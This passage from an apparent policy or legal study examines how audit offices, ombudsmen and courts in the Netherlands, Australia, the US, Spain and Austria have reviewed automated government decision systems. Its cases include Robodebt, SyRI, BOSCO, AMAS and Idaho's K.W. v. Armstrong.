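That argument does not apply to most automated decisions. Danielle Johnson lost about £184 each time she was paid early, far less than a lawsuit costs. A benefits agency makes millions of such decisions and can settle with the few claimants who hire a lawyer, without changing the software. A high win rate in court could therefore mean either that the agency's decisions are sound or that it settles the cases it would have lost.

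### Accepted and carried out

Audit offices and ombudsmen measure success by what happens to their recommendations, but they do not all measure the same thing. An agency *accepts* a recommendation by agreeing to it, but *carrying it out* means making the change, which may take years or never happen.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reports the share of its recommendations that agencies have carried out after four years. Its annual performance reports put this share at 75 per cent for fiscal year 2023 and 70 per cent for 2024, against a target of 80 per cent. The 2024 figure covers recommendations made in 2020, so it is weak evidence of how agencies respond to the GAO now.

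The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the EU's institutions, has published acceptance rates based on whether institutions replied positively to her proposals. They did so about four times in five between 2017 and 2020. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman checks whether councils have done what they agreed to do, and reported compliance above 99 per cent for 2022–23, although councils have no legal duty to follow its recommendations.

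The English ombudsman's higher compliance rate does not show that it has more power than the GAO. The ombudsman often asks a council to apologise to one family, pay a modest sum or reconsider one decision, while the GAO may ask a department to replace a computer system. If the ombudsman asked councils to rebuild their software, its compliance rate would probably fall, but it might help more people.

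A single percentage can also hide whether agencies reject recommendations or accept them and then fail to act. Suppose two agencies each receive 100 recommendations and carry out 60, but the first accepts 62 and the second accepts 95. The first agency openly disagrees with its auditor, and parliament can take a side. Someone needs to check whether the second does what it agreed to do, yet its acceptance rate alone would make it look much better than the first.

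### The Dutch audits of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is an audit office rather than a court, has the longest published series of algorithm audits. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reported that auditors could analyse every algorithm they examined and that none was a black box. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the office then worked with government organisations to write one.

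The requirements fall under four headings: governance, data and model, privacy, and IT management. Auditors ask, for example, whether the agency has stated what the algorithm is for, monitors its performance, can explain its results, has tested for discrimination, and controls who can change the program. Most of these questions concern the agency's precautions. An algorithm could meet nearly all the requirements and still produce many wrong answers, so the audit is closer to procedural than to substantive review.

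In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the list to nine government algorithms, and only three met every requirement. One assessed whether people were medically fit to drive, one matched traffic fines to number plates, and one checked benefit payments (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). None of the six organisations that failed knew which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

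Some had more serious faults. The national identity data office could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police had not checked for bias in the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which predicted where and when crime was likely.

Both simple rules and complex models failed the audit. The office's full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer), stresses that simple algorithms can affect citizens just as much as complex ones. One of the six systems that failed applies the rules for rent allowance, and the auditors found its IT controls weak. This system calculates €15.8 billion a year in allowances for 5.7 million households, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

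Nine algorithms are too few to estimate how many government systems are faulty. Even if the Netherlands Court of Audit had drawn them at random, six failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent. Auditing since then has been slow compared with the number of systems. The junior minister Szabó (2025) told parliament that the court's yearly audit would again examine three algorithms. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 organisations were using, or had used, 433 AI systems. At three a year, auditing all of them would take 144 years, though 167 were still experiments.

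Those organisations had put only 5 per cent of the systems in the public algorithm register, and for more than half of the systems they had not weighed the benefits against the risks. They rated most of their systems as minimal risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit warns in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that they have an incentive to give low ratings, because a low rating exempts a system from some requirements. An auditor who relied on these ratings to choose what to inspect could miss the systems that most needed inspection.

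### What happened after the 2022 audit

The responsible junior minister promised immediate action in 2022, but the Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The police kept using CAS for another three and a half years. They decided to phase it out from 1 December 2025 after their own evaluation, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*.

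The official explanation makes it hard to say whether the audit worked. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026), an exchange between a member of parliament and the justice minister, does not mention the Court of Audit. The minister says a new internal review process found that CAS no longer met current standards, and that repairing it would take more effort than it was worth. He also says the police changed the algorithm several times over ten years, partly because of concerns that others had raised. The police stopped using neighbourhood statistics, such as income and population make-up, after 2022, the year of the audit, but he does not say why.

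In a count of results, CAS would have been recorded as a failure in 2023 and might be recorded as a success in 2026. Neither count would show whether the police would have dropped the system without the audit, or whether the audit helped bring about the internal review that the minister credits.

A later audit of another police algorithm, iTrechter, had a better result. The algorithm searches data from number plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. In May 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* found that the police controlled most of 48 possible risks well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year.

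But the police had never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires for such large-scale processing, and their procedure ignored the risk of indirect discrimination. They also did not record what happened after the software flagged a car, so nobody could tell how often officers acted on an alert or whether it led to anything. This is a large gap because the police cannot show that the system works without those records. Counting controlled risks gives this failure no more weight than a weakness in the backups.

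### The Australian review of 23 agencies

In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information and privacy, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies for any statement that they made automated decisions. Legislation authorised all 23 to make such decisions, according to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. The review covered only published material.

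Four agencies, including the tax office and the welfare agency Services Australia, disclosed that they used automated decision-making. Nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on when and how to automate decisions. These counts come from IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

Four of the 23 agencies, or 17 per cent, disclosed that they automated decisions. That figure may understate the share that obeyed the law, because all 23 had permission to automate but some may never have done so. The review found outside evidence of automation at two other agencies. If only these six automated decisions, two thirds of the agencies using automation disclosed it, but if all 23 did, only 17 per cent disclosed it. A review of websites cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because it would miss agencies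 that automate decisions but publish nothing about it.

An agency's statement can be true and still give the public the wrong impression. One regulator said that it did not use AI without human oversight, while a program calculated the fees in its online portal. A fee calculator may not count as AI, but it still determines what people pay. The OAIC therefore recommended that agencies disclose every kind of automated decision-making, from simple calculators to machine learning, and publish a list of the decisions it is used for.

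Australian law already required agencies to publish information about their decision-making powers and the rules they apply. From 10 December 2026, their privacy policies must also state when a computer program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. Repeating the review in 2027 could show whether this specific duty works better than the earlier general one.

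### Why a high success rate can mislead

A reviewing body can raise its success rate by avoiding difficult cases. Suppose two countries each have 40 unlawful automated systems. Body A challenges only the 10 it is most confident about, and body B challenges all 40.

| | Body A | Body B |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful systems | 40 | 40 |
| Challenges | 10 | 40 |
| Agencies obey | 9 | 28 |
| Success rate per challenge | 90% | 70% |
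| Share of unlawful systems corrected | 22.5% | 70% |

Body A won 9 of its 10 cases, and body B won 28 of its 40. A has the better success rate, but B corrects about three times as many systems. B may also be no less persuasive, because A tried only the 10 easiest cases. If B won 9 of those too, it won 19 of the 30 harder ones.

B also suffers 12 defeats, compared with one for A. If Jesse Choper was right that controversy uses up political capital, those defeats might make agencies less willing to obey B in future. But if each country produced another 40 unlawful systems every year, B would still correct at least as many of them as A unless its success rate fell below 22.5 per cent. Caution would have to bring a very large benefit later to justify leaving 31 unlawful systems in place now.

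The comparison changes if most of the systems are lawful. Suppose A examined all 40 and challenged the only 10 that broke the law. Its published record would be the same, with 10 challenges and 9 successes, but it would have corrected 90 per cent of the unlawful systems. A body that challenged all 40 would have wrongly challenged 30 lawful ones. Readers cannot tell a timid reviewer from an accurate one by its published success rate, because the rate omits the unlawful systems that nobody challenged.

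Random audits could estimate the share of systems that are unlawful, provided the auditors had a complete list to draw from. If they picked 100 of the 433 Dutch AI systems at random and found 30 unlawful, the true share would probably lie between 22 and 38 per cent. The public registers are too incomplete for outsiders to draw such a sample. A reviewing body would also need to record which cases it considered and dropped, and why, so that others could see whether it was avoiding powerful agencies or had found nothing wrong.

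Follow-up should record dates as well as totals, because an agency may change its software after an auditor announces an inquiry but before the report appears. In that case, the review may have worked even though the report never recommended the change. Someone other than the agency would then have to test whether the change fixed the problem. Courts are less able than auditors to do this because they rarely learn what happens after they rule. *Judicial Accountability* (Bernstein, 2025) proposes that Congress create an office modelled on the GAO to track the effects of court decisions and report them to judges.

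## What courts have done in lawsuits over government software

Courts are often said to rule on notice, reasons, legal authority or access to information, and to avoid judging whether a model is accurate. Six well-known cases from the United States, the Netherlands, Spain and Austria mostly fit this description. In one, from Idaho, a federal judge went further and held that a budgeting tool was too unreliable to be lawful. The challengers won at least part of what they wanted in five of the six, but these are the cases scholars discuss most, so they don't show how often such lawsuits succeed.

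### Cuts and scores that people could not check

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously assessed each person's needs. The claimants alleged that the algorithm cut their care by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that it reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. They and their partners also conceded that they had missed the errors the claimants found and often lacked the expertise to find them.

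That testimony came from a federal lawsuit over notice. The department's letters did not explain the cuts, and the claimants won an injunction. In a separate state lawsuit, *Ledgerwood*, claimants argued that the department had adopted the new system without properly telling the public what it was changing. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the department in 2017, and a trial judge struck down the rule in May 2018 because the public notice was defective. The department moved to a different assessment in 2019. Neither court decided how many hours of care an accurate system would have given.

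Teachers in Houston, Texas, asked a court to rule on the accuracy of the software their school district used to rate them. The software compared pupils' test results with the results it had predicted for those pupils. A teacher could lose her job over a low score, but the software company treated its program as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company could reproduce a score. The district also refused to correct individual errors, because changing one teacher's data meant running the whole analysis again, which was expensive and could change everyone else's score.

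The teachers' union brought *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's property, including some jobs and benefits. In May 2017 a federal judge let that claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. Due process also has a substantive side, which forbids irrational policies, and the teachers argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissing anyone. The judge rejected this second claim because the government may use crude measures as long as they could plausibly serve a legitimate aim. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on their scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

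### Privacy, source code and a dead project

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined personal data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters could use it to avoid detection. Civil liberties groups sued, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect. The judges found that SyRI was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. Without the model, they could not check the government's account of what kind of software SyRI was.

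The government did not appeal. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a different law that allows certain partnerships of public and private bodies to pool data. Critics had nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI".

In Spain, the lawsuit was about access to source code from the start. A program called BOSCO checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. A 2009 law created the discount for an estimated five million households, and after a 2016 court ruling the government tightened the rules and made everyone register again by the end of 2018 (Free Software Foundation Europe [FSFE], 2026). After BOSCO refused people who were entitled to the discount, Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's source code.

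In February 2019 the national transparency council gave Civio some information but withheld the code of BOSCO. An appeal court agreed, partly to protect intellectual property, according to an earlier order of Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo (2024). On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) reversed that decision and ordered the government to provide the code. Civio (2025) reports that the judges refused to treat national security or intellectual property as absolute limits on the constitutional right to public information. The judges did not have to decide whether BOSCO applied the rules correctly. Anyone who wants a ruling on that would have to find errors in the code and then bring another case.

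The Austrian case began in August 2020, when the data protection authority banned AMAS, a system the public employment service was testing. AMAS estimated each job seeker's chances of finding work so that advisers could decide how much help to offer. Under the GDPR, an agency needs a legal basis for such profiling and faces strict limits on decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The authority thought some advisers might simply follow the score.

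The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban, reasoning that advisers settled on a plan only after talking to the job seeker. In December 2023 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment, and the lower court had to examine the law again. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again sided with the employment service. According to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that studies working conditions, the court concluded that advisers kept full authority over decisions and that AMAS did not breach the GDPR.

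The victory came too late to help the employment service, which had already had to delete all the AMAS data, and the project was over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. This is a risk of binding powers, since an order that a court later finds unlawful can end a project before the appeals finish. In a debate recorded by the Austrian Parliament, at least one politician regretted the regulator's ban and was glad that a court had annulled it.

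### The Idaho ruling on an unreliable tool

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live in the community instead of an institution. An assessor records answers about each person's needs, and software uses them to calculate an annual budget. It starts with a fixed sum, then adds or subtracts money for each answer. For one participant in 2011–12, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

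When the state reduced people's budgets in 2011, participants sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The case at first resembled the Arkansas litigation. The judge twice rejected the department's notices because they did not explain why people's budgets had fallen, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld his first decision. But the participants' lawyers had also obtained the data behind the tool and questioned the officials responsible for it.

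The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes flaws in the department's data. The department started with 3,512 participant records but could use only 733, about a fifth. (The judge put the loss at 66 per cent, which is roughly the share lost from the 2,200 records left after the department discarded the first batch.) Some records lacked assessments, others had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The department's analyst also found that one region was substantially under-represented.

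Officials estimated that the tool gave too little money to up to 10 or 15 per cent of its about 3,600 participants, which could mean 360 to 540 people. The department knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many budgets were too low. Staff used to reconsider the software's figure, and 62 per cent of reconsidered budgets went up, but the department abolished that process.

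The department replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound model and that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge answered that hundreds of budgets could be inadequate even if the average was satisfactory. He held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, in violation of due process.

The judge did not decide what a good tool would look like. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the existing one, and a judge cannot settle a genuine dispute of fact at that stage without hearing evidence. He told the department to draw up a plan with the claimants' lawyers and said he would impose a remedy if they failed to agree. He could condemn the existing tool without choosing between the experts because the most damaging facts came from the department's own staff and records.

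The same ruling dealt with appeals. A participant who wanted more money had to show a "health and safety" need, but the department had no written definition of one and gave no reasons when it refused a request. It also barred people from using the assessment booklet at hearings because a publisher owned the copyright. The judge ordered the department to write standards, give reasons and let people use the relevant pages of the booklet. He thought confidentiality orders could protect the publisher.

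The lawsuit may also have prolonged the fault. A programme manager testified that the department had always intended to test the tool regularly, but that lawyers had advised it to stop testing or improving the tool while the case continued.

### A decade without a replacement

The two sides settled, and in January 2017 the court approved an agreement that Idaho would build a new budget tool, ideally by 2019. The department chose an assessment called the SIS-A, whose publisher would not let participants see the user's manual. In August 2023 the court ruled that the state could not set budgets with the assessment while hiding the manual, and it confirmed this in March 2024 (ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). The ACLU, a civil liberties group that represents the claimants, reported in its press release on the 2023 ruling that 20 states and the District of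 Columbia used the same assessment (ACLU of Idaho, 2023).

The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, and the department had to choose again. By then it had missed a June 2022 court deadline. In its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt, though the judge called part of its defence "a close call". He accepted that the department had chosen the SIS-A in good faith after consulting the claimants' lawyers, but faulted it for delaying the launch without asking him for more time. Federal funding conditions would have required the department to run the old and new assessments side by side, and it had not looked for money to do this.

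The judge imposed a mild sanction, requiring the department to pay the claimants' lawyers for one year of monitoring. He refused to change the temporary budget rules, partly because the federal government and the state legislature would have had to approve it. He wrote that more than 13 years on the case had taught him that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" of this kind.

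A special master, an outsider who helps the court carry out the settlement, has worked on the new tool since late 2024. In September 2025 the department had three candidate tools left and expected to announce its choice by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. But the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) describes the department as still working to identify a model, after the court's orders sent it "back to square one".

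That overview also suggested that legislators could withdraw money they had approved in 2022 for new services under the settlement. Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that legislators later cut $21.8 million from payments to companies that provide daily support at home. Some lawmakers justified the cut by saying the earlier increase was meant for expanded services and a new budget tool, which a court order had prevented. Idaho was cutting spending in many areas that year, so legislators may have used the lawsuit to justify a cut they would have made anyway.

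Participants have still gained a lot from the case. Until a new tool is ready, each keeps their highest budget since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The court was much better at stopping the department from reducing budgets than at getting it to build a better tool.

### How far a court may look into the decision

American judges have another reason to avoid asking how an agency used its software. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum prices for firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, and the firms sued. In the resulting rulings, known as *Morgan v. United States*, the Supreme Court first held that the official who decides a case must consider the evidence. It later held that judges should not "probe the mental processes of the secretary" if he had given the hearing the law required. Under the *presumption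 of regularity*, courts now generally presume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is strong evidence of bad faith.

The presumption was designed for human decision-makers. It spares officials from testifying about their private reasoning every time someone sues. But if an official signs whatever a program recommends, the presumption can also prevent a court from discovering that nobody exercised any judgment.

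Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, proposed recalibrating the presumption in The Regulatory Review's *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*. Courts would check whether officials clearly recognised the risks of relying on techniques too complex or opaque for them to understand fully. The Arkansas officials who could not explain the algorithm would have had trouble meeting that standard. Cuéllar concedes that his proposal raises difficult questions about how much internal evidence claimants could demand. Agencies might also respond by having officials sign a standard statement that they understood the risks, again replacing useful work with visible effort.

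His second proposal is to compare the reasons an agency gives with the techniques it uses. He contrasts a programme that freezes the assets of organisations meeting a statutory threshold of suspicion with an algorithm that keeps redefining that threshold as new information arrives. The agency's public explanation would describe the statutory threshold even if the agency were using the algorithm.

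Suppose a benefits agency says that it suspends payments when a claimant's reported income is more than 20 per cent below the figure in tax records, but a machine-learning model actually chooses whom to suspend. If a sample of 1,000 suspensions includes 300 people whose figures differ by less than 20 per cent, the stated reason is false for those 300. A court could establish this without deciding how well the model detects fraud. It would need access to the cases and a competent person to count them.

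American law already allows some comparison of this kind. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had decided to add it before looking for a justification. Cuéllar's proposal would extend this concern to agencies that may be sincere about their reasons but mistaken about what their software does.

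### Whether automation weakens the case for agencies

Most legal criticism of government software treats it as a replacement for a human decision-maker and asks how to restore the rights people had before, such as notice and a hearing. Calo and Citron raise a more basic objection, which starts from the reasons agencies have power. The American constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and they argue that Congress may hand part of that power to agencies because the world is too complicated for legislators to manage directly. Agencies are supposed to have expertise and adapt quickly to new circumstances, and courts defer to them for similar reasons.

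An agency that buys a system it does not understand gives up its expertise. If the system also applies the same fixed treatment to everyone and cannot give reasons, the agency loses its flexibility too. Calo and Citron conclude that automation can undermine the justification for having the agency at all. They recommend that agencies choose technology that improves their expertise and responsiveness, and do not want to abolish agencies or keep them from using software.

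Their argument fits Arkansas well, but Idaho less so. The Idaho department built its budget tool from its own records, and its analyst could identify serious faults in the data when he looked, so the agency had some expertise but failed to use it. Agencies have also always relied on outside specialists, such as doctors and engineers, whose methods officials could not reproduce. An agency that can test whether a program works, and is willing to stop using one that doesn't, may have the expertise it needs even if it could not have written the program.

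The argument is useful to a court mainly as a reason to defer less to the agency. If officials testify that they have no expertise in their own software, the reason for deferring to them under *Baltimore Gas* no longer applies. A judge in a benefits case cannot use the argument to decide whether Congress should have created the department.

Calo and Citron also describe how the software behind Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public consultation required for new regulations. Programmers had in effect written law, including a rule that ended Medicaid for breast cancer patients based on income and asset limits that no statute authorised. Courts can handle this problem with ordinary rules on legal authority, because a judge can compare such a rule with the statute without knowing anything about statistics.

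### Political caution or ordinary law

There are two possible explanations for why procedural rulings are common. Judges may be protecting their political capital. An agency can fix a notice easily, so it is less likely to defy an order to do that than an order to abandon a system, and a judge who doesn't address the statistics avoids the risk of getting them wrong. Alternatively, judges may simply be deciding the claims in front of them under laws that mostly concern procedure. The difference would show in cases where claimants challenge a model's accuracy, have good evidence and have a legal rule that makes accuracy relevant. A court protecting its political capital would still rule on procedure alone, while a court simply deciding the claims in front of it would rule on accuracy too.

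| Case | Evidence about accuracy | Main ground of decision | Did a court judge accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Officials' admissions and errors that claimants found | Notice to claimants and to the public | No |
| Houston | Criticism from experts, who could not inspect the program | Teachers' inability to check scores | Only to say that the constitution permits crude measures |
| Idaho | The agency's own data, estimates and witnesses | Notice, appeals and unreliability | Yes |
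| SyRI | None, because the model was secret | Privacy | No |
| BOSCO | Reports of wrong refusals | Right to information | No, Civio had asked only for access |
| Austria | Not part of the dispute | Data protection law | No |

The Idaho case is the best test of whether judges limit their rulings to save political capital. The judge could have ruled for the claimants on the notices and appeals alone, but also ruled against the tool itself. That is easier to explain if judges are willing to rule on accuracy when the evidence is clear and the law allows it.

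The Houston judge also addressed accuracy, but under a test that almost any policy can pass. In Idaho, the judge applied the *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) test, which weighs the person's interest, the risk that existing procedures will wrongly deprive her of it, and the cost of better safeguards. A high error rate counts heavily under that test but hardly at all under the one on which the Houston teachers lost. American claimants who want a court to consider accuracy therefore have a better chance if they present errors as a failure of procedure.

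The SyRI ruling also fits poorly with the simple view that courts are politically cautious. A trial court struck down national legislation, one of the most confrontational things a court can do, when it could have kept the law and ordered the government to disclose a little more. But the ruling was less final than it looked, because the judges' reasoning left parliament free to pass a more transparent law.

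The Spanish and Austrian cases do little to show which explanation is right, because nobody asked the courts to measure the software's accuracy. By the time of the last Austrian ruling, the project had already ended, so the judges had no reason to fear defiance. They still considered only data protection law, as the legal explanation would predict, but a ruling in the agency's favour would have carried little risk anyway.

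Political caution better explains the remedies. The Idaho judge left the repair to the parties, and in 2025 he rejected a change that might have put him in conflict with the state legislature. But caution may not be why he rejected it, since he had good reason to think the change would delay the new tool and harm the people it was meant to help. He had also kept the state from cutting those people's budgets for over a decade, which a judge anxious to avoid conflict probably would not have done.

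On this evidence, the law and the available proof are a better explanation than political caution for why courts rule on procedure. However, lawyers choose their claims with judges in mind, and if they expect judges to be wary of statistics, they will lead with the claim that a notice was defective. The judges' caution would then shape the claims without appearing in any judgment. To detect it, researchers would have to study the arguments that lawyers considered and dropped, as well as the cases that agencies settled.

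Danielle Johnson's case also depended on proof, and a calendar was enough to show the error. A secret model gives claimants no such evidence, so they may need a ruling like BOSCO before they can bring a case like *K.W.* The law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho have proposed that agencies routinely compare their software's decisions with human ones, which would give judges evidence of the software's accuracy without requiring anyone to read the code.

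## Australian ombudsman investigations of automated systems, 2017 to 2026

The Houston teachers and the Spanish campaigners needed a judge's help to see how a program worked. An ombudsman can ask the agency directly for its rules, emails and legal advice, but cannot order it to change anything. Four Australian investigations show that what an ombudsman finds depends heavily on the questions asked. In the first, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, accepted a debt scheme that the government later conceded was unlawful.

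### How Robodebt turned a year's wages into a debt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which made the payments, used software to look for people who had under-reported their wages. The software took each person's yearly wages from tax office records, divided the total by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight, a method known as income averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software then compared the average with the income the person had reported, and the department invited them to disprove any difference. If they could not, it demanded the money back.

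Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives A$500 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights, which is exactly what the law allows. Her wages for the year come to A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. At that income her benefit would have been

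500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

The software concludes that the department overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, and she gets a demand for A$5,850. She owes nothing.

Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same wage all year, but not for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to claim benefits for part of a year. Some debts dated back to 2010–11, so a claimant might need payslips from an employer that had since closed. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the unlawful debts totalled about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people.

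### Why losing at the tribunal cost so little

Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the predecessor of the Administrative Review Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an income average could not prove a debt. Other members agreed. The department followed each ruling in the case concerned but continued to average other claimants' income.

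The tribunal published welfare decisions only at its second level, and the department never appealed there to defend averaging, so its first-level defeats set no public precedent. The department could lose every case and still keep most of its claims, as long as few people appealed. For example, if it raised 1,000 false debts of A$2,000 each, and 20 people went to the tribunal and won, it would lose A$40,000 and keep its claim to the other A$1.96 million.

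### What the Ombudsman accepted in 2017

By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and some critics suggested it was unlawful. The department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Ombudsman opened an own-motion investigation. His office looked closely at how the department treated people, including whether its letters were clear and whether claimants could get help. It did not obtain an independent answer to the main legal question of whether an average could establish a debt at all. In April 2017 the Ombudsman nevertheless concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation and policy.

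A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, later investigated how he came to that view. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advice from 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. According to the royal commission's findings, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, Serena Wilson, a senior official, did not mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. The department then obtained new advice in favour of the scheme. The royal commission found that this advice was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

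The department eventually gave the Ombudsman both pieces of advice, with a misleading explanation. It claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, and that officials had since changed how the scheme used averaging so that it no longer needed new legislation. The department withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that this claim was false.

The Department of Human Services also influenced the report's wording. Ombudsmen usually show an agency a draft so that it can correct errors, but in this case the department's officials suggested passages that the Ombudsman's staff adopted. One official told colleagues that they had a chance, in effect, to co-write the report.

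The Ombudsman's report probably made matters worse for the people the scheme was pursuing. Its recommendations, such as clearer communication, made the scheme easier to deal with but left the unlawful calculation in place. The scheme resumed, and the government could answer critics by citing an independent inquiry, the kind of harmful endorsement that models of review predict. Averaging continued for more than two years. It ended soon after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, one of the Commonwealth's most senior legal advisers, said that parts of the process did not comply with the law.

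Deception explains only part of the failure. The Ombudsman had the 2014 advice before he published, so his office knew that government lawyers had doubted the scheme. He could have recommended in 2017 that the department seek the Solicitor-General's advice. The law on averaging did not change between then and 2019, so the answer would probably have been the same as it was in 2019.

### Nine years to a finding of corruption

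The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which can investigate federal officials but not convict them. The NACC at first decided not to investigate, but reversed that decision and began work in April 2025. In March 2026 it found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services, for misleading officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. It cleared the other four people.

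The case of Catherine Halbert, one of those four, shows how hard it is to prove this kind of misconduct. The royal commission found that she knowingly took part in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined more than 40 witnesses and concluded that her conduct was not corrupt.

Nobody will be prosecuted as a result of these findings. Wilson and Withnell made important admissions during the investigation, but prosecutors cannot use them in a criminal trial, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the remaining evidence too weak to refer. Officials now know that misleading an ombudsman can be exposed, but in this case exposure took nine years. The royal commission's recommended reforms to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are probably a stronger protection. They include a legal duty on officials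 to use their best endeavours to assist. The anti-corruption commission considered those reforms sufficient and made no recommendations of its own.

### Asking a lawyer whom the agency could not ignore

The New South Wales Ombudsman, a separate state institution, faced a similar legal question about Revenue NSW, which collects the state's taxes and fines. If someone does not pay a fine, Revenue NSW can make a garnishee order, which requires the person's bank to hand over money from their account. The agency automated the process, and the number of orders rose from about 7,000 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. People on welfare payments complained that the orders had emptied their accounts.

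Revenue NSW was already improving its hardship rules, including by using a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people and spare them from orders. The Ombudsman could have asked only for more changes like these, but he also asked barristers whether software could lawfully make the orders. The statute allowed an official to make an order but did not require one, so someone had to decide in each case whether to use the power. A program that issues an order whenever certain conditions are met does not make that decision.

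Revenue NSW responded to concerns about the process by having a staff member approve lists of orders that the software had prepared. In a 2021 report that published the barristers' advice, the Ombudsman warned that adding human approval to an automated process does not by itself make the process lawful. The decisions are still automated if the staff member approves thousands of orders at once without considering any of them.

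An agency can respond to a barrister's opinion by getting another one, and neither is binding. Advice from the state's Solicitor General was much harder to dismiss because he is the government's senior legal adviser. His advice settled whether the automated process was lawful, and in 2024 the Ombudsman could report that it had been unlawful, not just legally doubtful. The Ombudsman did not need to work out how many of the orders an official would have refused to make.

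The main difference from 2017 is this step. A Solicitor-General's opinion also ended Robodebt, but only after the Ombudsman's approval had helped the scheme survive for two more years. A reviewing body can obtain such advice without the power to issue binding orders. The advice makes defiance riskier for the agency, because a claimant who sued could expect to win and officials could no longer say they had believed the system was lawful. However, it only addresses questions of law, not whether a fraud score or a medical assessment is accurate.

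### When the law changed and the software did not

The legal error that the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2025 was easier to demonstrate. The Targeted Compliance Framework is a computerised system that checks whether people on unemployment benefits attend appointments and look for work. A change in the law in April 2022 gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a person's payments in certain circumstances, but the software kept cancelling them automatically.

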